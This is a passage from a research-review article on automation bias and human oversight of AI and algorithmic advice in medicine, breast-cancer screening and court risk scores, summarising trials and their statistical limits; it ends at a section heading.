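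The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to flawed AI advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so it is unclear whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Doctors also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with ordinary reference material, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped so little, but Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts and others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

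AI has helped more with tasks such as finding growths during a colonoscopy. Sánchez suggests this is because the output is easier to check. A doctor can check a spot that software highlights in an image by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

Expertise made a larger difference in a study of skin disease led by Orson Xu at Columbia University. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, made diagnoses with an AI that explained its reasoning. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the research, explanations raised the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to its errors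 more than experienced doctors did. People who lack an expert's knowledge to test an explanation against may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

Evidence from working clinics is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who had not. This counts against the idea that the doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. But the analysis did not look separately at cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it cannot show how well the doctors would have caught its errors.

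### Do people defer more because the adviser is a machine?

Some of this deference may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

A much larger experiment found that it can matter whether people are told a judgement came from a person or an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of schoolwork that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was always wrong. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI had.

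When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

The teachers could work out the fair mark by counting, because a list told them which of the five answers were right. Leaving the harsh mark alone would have put them 3 points off, so both groups corrected only about half of the error. Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with the AI label.

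Goulas and colleagues found that teachers who rated the AI's ability more highly corrected its harsh mark less. They suggest that severity made the AI seem competent. The effect appeared among younger teachers and those confident with technology but not clearly among the others, although the differences between these groups were uncertain. If other professionals behave the same way, reviewers could be least likely to correct a machine when its error hurts the person being judged.

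### Noticing that a system has stopped working

Errors can also become more common as a system deteriorates. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

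The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. It was then right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. As a further clue, the sound and the on-screen graph in the last set came from different recordings.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Answering first is a popular remedy for automation bias because it makes people examine the evidence before a machine can influence them.

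Judging first showed no benefit in this trial. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. In the last set, participants who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. Those who judged first were right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing because there were only two possible answers. Their first answers had not become less accurate during the experiment, so they lost accuracy by abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, the trial is only weak evidence that judging first does harm.

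The participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

In Xu's study, by contrast, both the public and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, according to Columbia DBMI. The two studies differed in their tasks and in how often the AI was wrong. Their results are compatible if judging first helps people resist a mistaken suggestion only when they trust their own judgement. Many of the heart-sound participants rated their skill with a stethoscope as middling, and they had just heard that the AI was 96% accurate.

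A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment* lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Participants in the heart-sound trial had the time, authority and means to intervene, since they could replay each recording as often as they liked and overrule the AI with one answer. But they lacked knowledge of the system, because their information about its accuracy was out of date.

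Individual users may find it hard to gain that knowledge. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot easily judge a system's accuracy across a whole hospital. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for finding such failures, since they can compare the system's output with results from many patients.

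### When a display of uncertainty helps

In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, even though showing uncertainty could direct people's attention to the most doubtful answers.

One possible reason is that a display can also discourage checking. In a made-up example, an AI gets 20 of 100 cases wrong. Without a display, a doctor catches half the errors. The hospital then adds a light that turns red for doubtful answers and green for the rest. The doctor now catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 10% of those marked green.

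| Errors marked red | Errors marked green | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 14 | 6.8 | 13.2 |

The light helps only if it marks more than half of the errors red. Below that, the false reassurance of a green light makes the doctor miss more errors than the red lights help them catch. The example also leaves out the time the doctor spends on correct answers marked red. If there are many of these, the doctor may start to ignore the light.

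Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour.

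The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be very small or large. These physicians received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped.

Each rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families, so the trial tested a second opinion on ChatGPT's advice rather than ChatGPT's own confidence in it. Models can be very overconfident, so a display based on ChatGPT's self-assessment might have shown green for many of its mistakes, much like the last row of the table.

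Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. If researchers alter a sound recommendation, a different model has a good chance of noticing the error, but if a model errs because the case is misleading or the medical literature is thin, other models may make the same mistake and rate the answer highly. The method needs testing on errors the adviser made itself.

### Words, numbers and practice

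Most people who use a chatbot see no confidence signal such as a traffic light, so they must judge its confidence from its words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

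Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

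Hedging therefore changes what people do, but it improves their decisions only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. A chatbot that began every reply with "I'm not sure" would lower trust in both its right and wrong answers.

A single accuracy figure for the whole system can become outdated. The heart-sound participants had an exact figure for the AI's accuracy, but it came from earlier tests and did not change as the AI failed. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that it led people to overestimate the system. The benchmark figure in the trial by Qazi and colleagues could do the same if hospitals kept displaying it after their patients or the software changed.

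People may also need practice before they can use a signal well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and were not told whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the outcomes.

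Feedback appeared to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.3, though the margin of error includes zero. Persuasive explanations may mislead people, but those who learn from feedback which explanations came with wrong answers can start to recognise the misleading ones.

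None of the experiments compared participants who received feedback with participants who didn't, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn little from late or unreliable feedback, which is common at work. A radiologist may wait months to learn that a scan showed cancer, and a recruiter rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

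### Do people lose skill when a machine helps?

Bainbridge also predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer practised. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly in doctors who use AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced software to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious areas on the screen during a colonoscopy, but the doctors still performed some procedures without it.

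The researchers compared these unassisted procedures in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

The result fits Bainbridge's argument, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software. The patients who had unassisted procedures after the software arrived may have differed from earlier patients, or detection may have been falling for another reason. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. The study did not measure what caused the decline, and doctors may have been less vigilant while waiting for a prompt that never came.

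Even if the loss is real, patients could still benefit overall. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, similar software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital gained 14.4 points with the software and lost 6 points without it, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used the software in more than about 30% of procedures. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different hospitals, and neither study measured deaths from cancer.

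The loss of skill would matter most when the software broke down or a doctor moved to a hospital without it. It would also weaken human review, since a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is less likely to notice one that the software misses. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making doctors judge before they see the AI's answer could help preserve their skills, though it did not improve accuracy in the team's trial and would take more time. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI, and study whether these checks give early warning of a decline.

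## What happened when breast screening used an algorithm's confidence to direct radiologists?

Breast screening has provided the largest tests of these ideas in ordinary care. Programmes in Germany and Sweden used an algorithm's score to direct radiologists while they screened women, whereas Google's CoDoC only sorted past mammograms. Researchers then counted the cancers the radiologists found and, in Sweden, the ones they missed.

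### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. If either suspects cancer, a small group of radiologists discusses the images and decides whether to recall the woman, which means inviting her back for tests such as an ultrasound or a biopsy. In the German study described below, radiologists recalled 42 of every 1,000 women screened. Ten of those 42 had a biopsy, and six turned out to have cancer.

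Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries are short of radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which double reading found only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading.

Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within about two years if there is no next one. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening, so their number is an important measure of how well a programme works. More careful reading can prevent only some of them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms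 in 119 Swiss cases and saw signs of cancer in 37.

### PRAIM: tags and alerts in Germany

The PRAIM study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Software from the company Vara scored every examination but acted only when it was confident. It tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist read one of the most suspicious examinations and judged it clear, an alert then appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The examinations in between, about 39% of those in the AI group, got neither a tag nor an alert. The developers had set the thresholds on past cases, aiming to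 tag 60% of examinations as normal and to trigger an alert for 1.5%.

An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software. In this group of 260,739 women, the software classified 3,959 examinations as suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, because an alert did not appear if they had already marked the images as suspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that the programme would otherwise have missed these cancers, but each woman had a second reader, who might have caught some of them.

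People also corrected the software. Radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to a group discussion despite a "normal" tag, and found 20 cancers among them.

| | Radiologist accepted an alert | Radiologist questioned a "normal" examination |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 1,077 | 8,032 |
| Recalls | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Recalls per cancer | 2.7 | 95 |

The alerts found ten times as many cancers with far fewer recalls, but the 20 women would have been wrongly told they were clear if the tag had been final. The tag may also have made some radiologists less watchful. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 "normal" examinations in the AI group, compared with 2.3 in the control group, where both radiologists used ordinary software. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and the two groups differed in other ways, so the difference is worth investigating but doesn't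 prove automation bias.

### What the German comparison can prove

The groups differed because radiologists chose when to use the tool. Some read all the "normal" examinations in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI software initially could not enlarge all four images at once, and marks made in one program did not display properly in the other during group discussions. Switching programs left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan.

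They instead estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given its pair of readers and whether the software had tagged it "normal". They gave most weight to the kinds of examination that were about equally likely to end up in either group. If a pair of radiologists used the AI software for 90 of 100 similar examinations, each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 a weight of 0.9, so each group's total weight is 9. With an even split, each total would be 25.

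| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more detected cancers, with a margin of error from 5.7% to 30.8%. The finding that recalls did not rise depends much more on the adjustment, since the unadjusted figures show 16% more recalls with AI.

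The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways and got similar results. They also tested their method on a placebo, which should have had no effect. The test showed a 0.8% difference in detection, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it cannot rule out a moderate bias. The adjustment distinguishes only between "normal" and other examinations, so some bias would remain if radiologists moved the most suspicious of the others to their usual software.

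Some of the authors worked for Vara, which also monitored the software's output during the study. The team has published its data and code, so other researchers can redo the analysis.

### MASAI: one reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish trial, MASAI, avoided this problem by assigning 105,934 women at random to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the mammogram without them. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

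The investigators checked safety after the first 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000, but the rate was 6.1. Lång and colleagues reported how the cancers found in that group were spread across the scores.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
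| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The score therefore separated the cases well, which a rule for directing radiologists requires. Having a second reader for everyone with a score of 1 to 7 would have added more than 30,000 readings in a group where the first reader had found six cancers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gave the results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without it. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI, 61,248 compared with 109,692, but the investigators did not measure the time saved.

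### Why "non-inferior" does not mean "fewer"

Interval cancers were the trial's main outcome. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly less effective than the old one. The investigators decide in advance how much worse would be acceptable, and the method passes if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. In MASAI, the limit was 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the method narrowly passed. The investigators considered the saved work when they chose this limit. At the control group's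 rate, 20% more would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Someone who gives less weight to radiologists' time might have chosen a stricter limit.

The trial therefore gives good evidence that halving the reading work did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduced them. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, about 41% of such trials would still show a gap at least as large as the one observed. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives that gap as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a margin of error from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

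Even so, ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026), a press release from the company that makes Transpara, announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate". An independent radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also described a 12% reduction as established. The company added that the more aggressive types of interval cancer fell by 27%. The counts were 43 and 59, and a standard approximation puts their ratio between 0.49 and 1.08, so chance could explain this difference too.

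If the true reduction were 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women for an 80% chance of detecting it. England launched a trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Some interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, so more reading will not find them, but an AI score can also be used to send women for a better test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial in women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI score indicated a high risk. The rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure" was less than a fifth as high among those who had an additional MRI scan.

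### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

MASAI did show a clear improvement in sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity can rise without any fall in missed cancers:

sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and the value of finding those extra cancers depends on how they would have developed if left untreated.

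Some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused harm. Finding them is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery, drugs and worry for no benefit. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. In PRAIM, one extra cancer was found per 1,000 women, and in situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of that increase. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the margin of error includes no increase.

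The Swedish results are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Radiologists using AI found no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts, which are the least likely to spread. They found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six without AI. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer. Most of the other 65 were probably either cancers that a later screening would have found anyway or cases of overdiagnosis. Counting the cancers found at the next round would help to distinguish these, because that round should find fewer if AI mainly finds cancers earlier. Lång and colleagues also point out that a more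 sensitive method finds unusually many cancers the first time a programme uses it, because it clears a backlog of undetected cases.

Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Sánchez notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science for *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". That makes it a sensible trial outcome, but MASAI did not show a reduction in interval cancers, so the trial cannot support a claim of fewer deaths. Tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, also gives reason for caution. It finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but Lång and colleagues wrote in 2023 that studies had not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

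### Could the software clear women by itself?

A radiologist read every mammogram in both studies. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading work would have fallen by 57%, and recalls would have dropped from 38.3 to 32.6 per 1,000. Detection would have stayed about 17% above the control group's rate, because the programme would have missed only the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag.

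This calculation used decisions that radiologists had already made. It leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, which only follow-up can reveal. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images the same way, although cancer would be more than twice as common in those images. Lång and colleagues expected that knowing how common cancer is would influence radiologists, and designed MASAI to take advantage of this.

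Radiologists also use information that is not in the image. Among the first 80,000 women in the Swedish trial, they recalled 114 with scores of 1 to 9 because the women had reported symptoms such as a lump. Software that automatically cleared women with low scores would need another way to deal with such reports.

The number of cancers lost would also vary between programmes. In the Swedish safety analysis, radiologists found 2.5% of the AI group's cancers in examinations scored 1 to 7. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of Transpara on 117,709 past examinations from Norway in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, and 4.3% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening had those scores. Most other evidence on how to fit AI into screening is also retrospective. Of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*,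 a meta-analysis from January 2026, 11 were simulations on past cases.

### What made this work?

Breast screening produces a reliable record of its errors. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries identify many of the cancers that screening missed. Developers can therefore set thresholds using confirmed results, and a programme can find out within a few years whether its rule for directing radiologists misses cancers.

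The task was also narrow. Radiologists had to decide whether to recall a woman, and they could check a marked spot by looking at it. They also used their own judgment. In MASAI, they were instructed to recall the women with roughly the highest 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms low.

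Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in MASAI had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two could read a mammogram alone. They may also have improved with practice. The gain in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the software as they learned the results of their recalls. Chance could explain the increase, but most of the laboratory experiments in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone lacked such feedback on people's decisions.

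Radiologists and software also missed different cancers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the Transpara software to ordinary double reading for 15,356 German women. The software found 10 cancers that both radiologists had missed, and at least one radiologist found 13 cancers that the software had scored below 10. Four of those 13 were triple-negative, whereas all the invasive cancers that only the software found were slower-growing. Using the software as an extra reader raised recalls from 689 to 838.

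Results therefore depend on how a programme uses the score. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis from September 2026, compares MASAI, in which detection rose by 29%, with a trial in which software replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by 4%. It calculates an average across three such studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

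A software update can change which women get a second reader. When Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara, the newer one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers with a score of 10 stayed at about 45%, but 23 of the 200 rose to that score and 24 dropped below it. Under MASAI's rule, the 24 women whose scores dropped would have had two readers before the update and one after it.

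## Does human review prevent wrong decisions in courts and public agencies?

Courts and public agencies rely on people to correct the algorithms that score defendants, families and benefit claimants. They often have much less information about their mistakes than a breast screening programme, which can use biopsies and cancer registries to find out which of its decisions were wrong. A judge who jails someone, for example, never finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

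### Risk scores at sentencing

Most risk scores used in criminal courts are simple checklists. A defendant gets points for factors such as age and earlier convictions, and a higher total means a higher expected risk of reoffending. Judges almost always make the final decision.

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud offences. The state wanted to keep the 25% with the lowest risk out of jail or prison, or at least shorten their time there. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, the judge's cover sheet had a ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The exact score was on a later page, without an estimate of the chance of reoffending.

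Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the risk-score cut-off with similar defendants just above it. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore had an effect, but judges followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but a normal jail term was within them, so they could ignore the recommendation without explanation.

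Overall, judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and total incarceration stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

One reason is that judges had aims the score left out. Young people reoffend more often, so they scored high, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. A judge who overrides the score to spare a 19-year-old may accept the estimated risk but consider the defendant less to blame.

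Other overrides are harder to defend. The gap between black and white defendants' sentences widened in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no such widening statewide, but could not rule out a moderate one.

Taking away the judges' discretion would also have had drawbacks. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that strictly following the algorithm would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and AI, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the simulation also produced slightly more reoffending.

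Virginia's separate score for sex offenders allowed judges to exceed the usual maximum for people with high scores and never recommended a shorter sentence, yet it lowered average sentences for rape. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover, because they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently reoffended.

### A randomised trial of bail decisions

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. After an arrest, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to demand cash bail. In a random half of hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers received a report called the Public Safety Assessment. It used age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime. It also flagged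 a raised risk of violence and recommended either a signature bond or cash bail. Commissioners could disregard the report.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The percentages in this table come from their counts.

| | Commissioner did not see the report | Commissioner saw the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
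| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the report recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond, when the report recommended it | 85% | 89% |

Commissioners who had not seen the recommendation matched it about 70% of the time, so a high rate of agreement does not prove that people rely on a machine. Showing them the report raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Even with the report, they rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail.

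To find out whether the commissioners' decisions improved, the researchers had to count unnecessary demands for cash bail. Cash bail is unnecessary if the person would have come to court and stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but nobody can observe this once the commissioner has demanded cash.

Random assignment avoids the problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, and an unknown number *N* in each would behave well on a signature bond. *N* is about the same in both groups because people were assigned by chance. If commissioners without the report release 550 of these *N* people on a signature bond, they demand unnecessary bail from the other *N* − 550. If commissioners with the report release 570, they demand it from *N* − 570. The report has then prevented 20 unnecessary demands, whatever *N* is.

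By this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving commissioners the report did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also estimated that if the recommendation had been final, it would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the commissioners' own decisions. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person, was also harsher than the commissioners. Human control therefore avoided some harm in this county, but the commissioners did as well without the report.

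The results for the full trial were similar. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that people committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the report and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The report did change some decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%, mainly because commissioners demanded small amounts of bail more often.

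Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score was weak, since people with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail also seemed to have little influence on behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would respond to it, for example by misbehaving on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect score and a commissioner who always used it well could have prevented misconduct in only about one case in 20.

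### Why judges differ from people in experiments

In experiments, doctors and teachers often accepted a machine's wrong advice. An algorithm's estimate can also act as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which professional judges were susceptible to anchoring. They also describe a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2019) in which people predicted defendants' behaviour. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. The advice also affected predictions about high-risk black and white defendants differently.

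However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from real courts does not suggest that judges over-rely on algorithms. Judges often override risk scores, and in Virginia the scores lost influence over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Dane County followed the recommendations they were shown 70% of the time, but in Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, 70% is how often decisions matched the recommendations when judges had not seen them.

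The difference between laboratory and court probably has a lot to do with the task. In a typical laboratory study, members of the public see a short list of facts, the same ones the algorithm uses, and are paid for accurate predictions. The algorithm's score may well be the best information they have. A judge also hears from lawyers, reads police reports and sees the defendant. At sentencing, the judge has to consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk that the score estimates.

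Frequent overrides do not show that judges catch errors, because a judge could reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. In Dane County, seeing the report did not clearly make commissioners better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Judges also differ in how well they use their extra information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which found that some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave.

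A 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, also covered in the review, found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. In simulations, the study's algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures assume that the algorithm's recommendations take effect, but judges in Virginia and Dane County often rejected recommendations from algorithms. The figures also come from a more sophisticated algorithm than the checklists that most courts use.

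Studies of real courts have found much smaller effects. Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 non-randomised studies and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### A hotline with faulty scores

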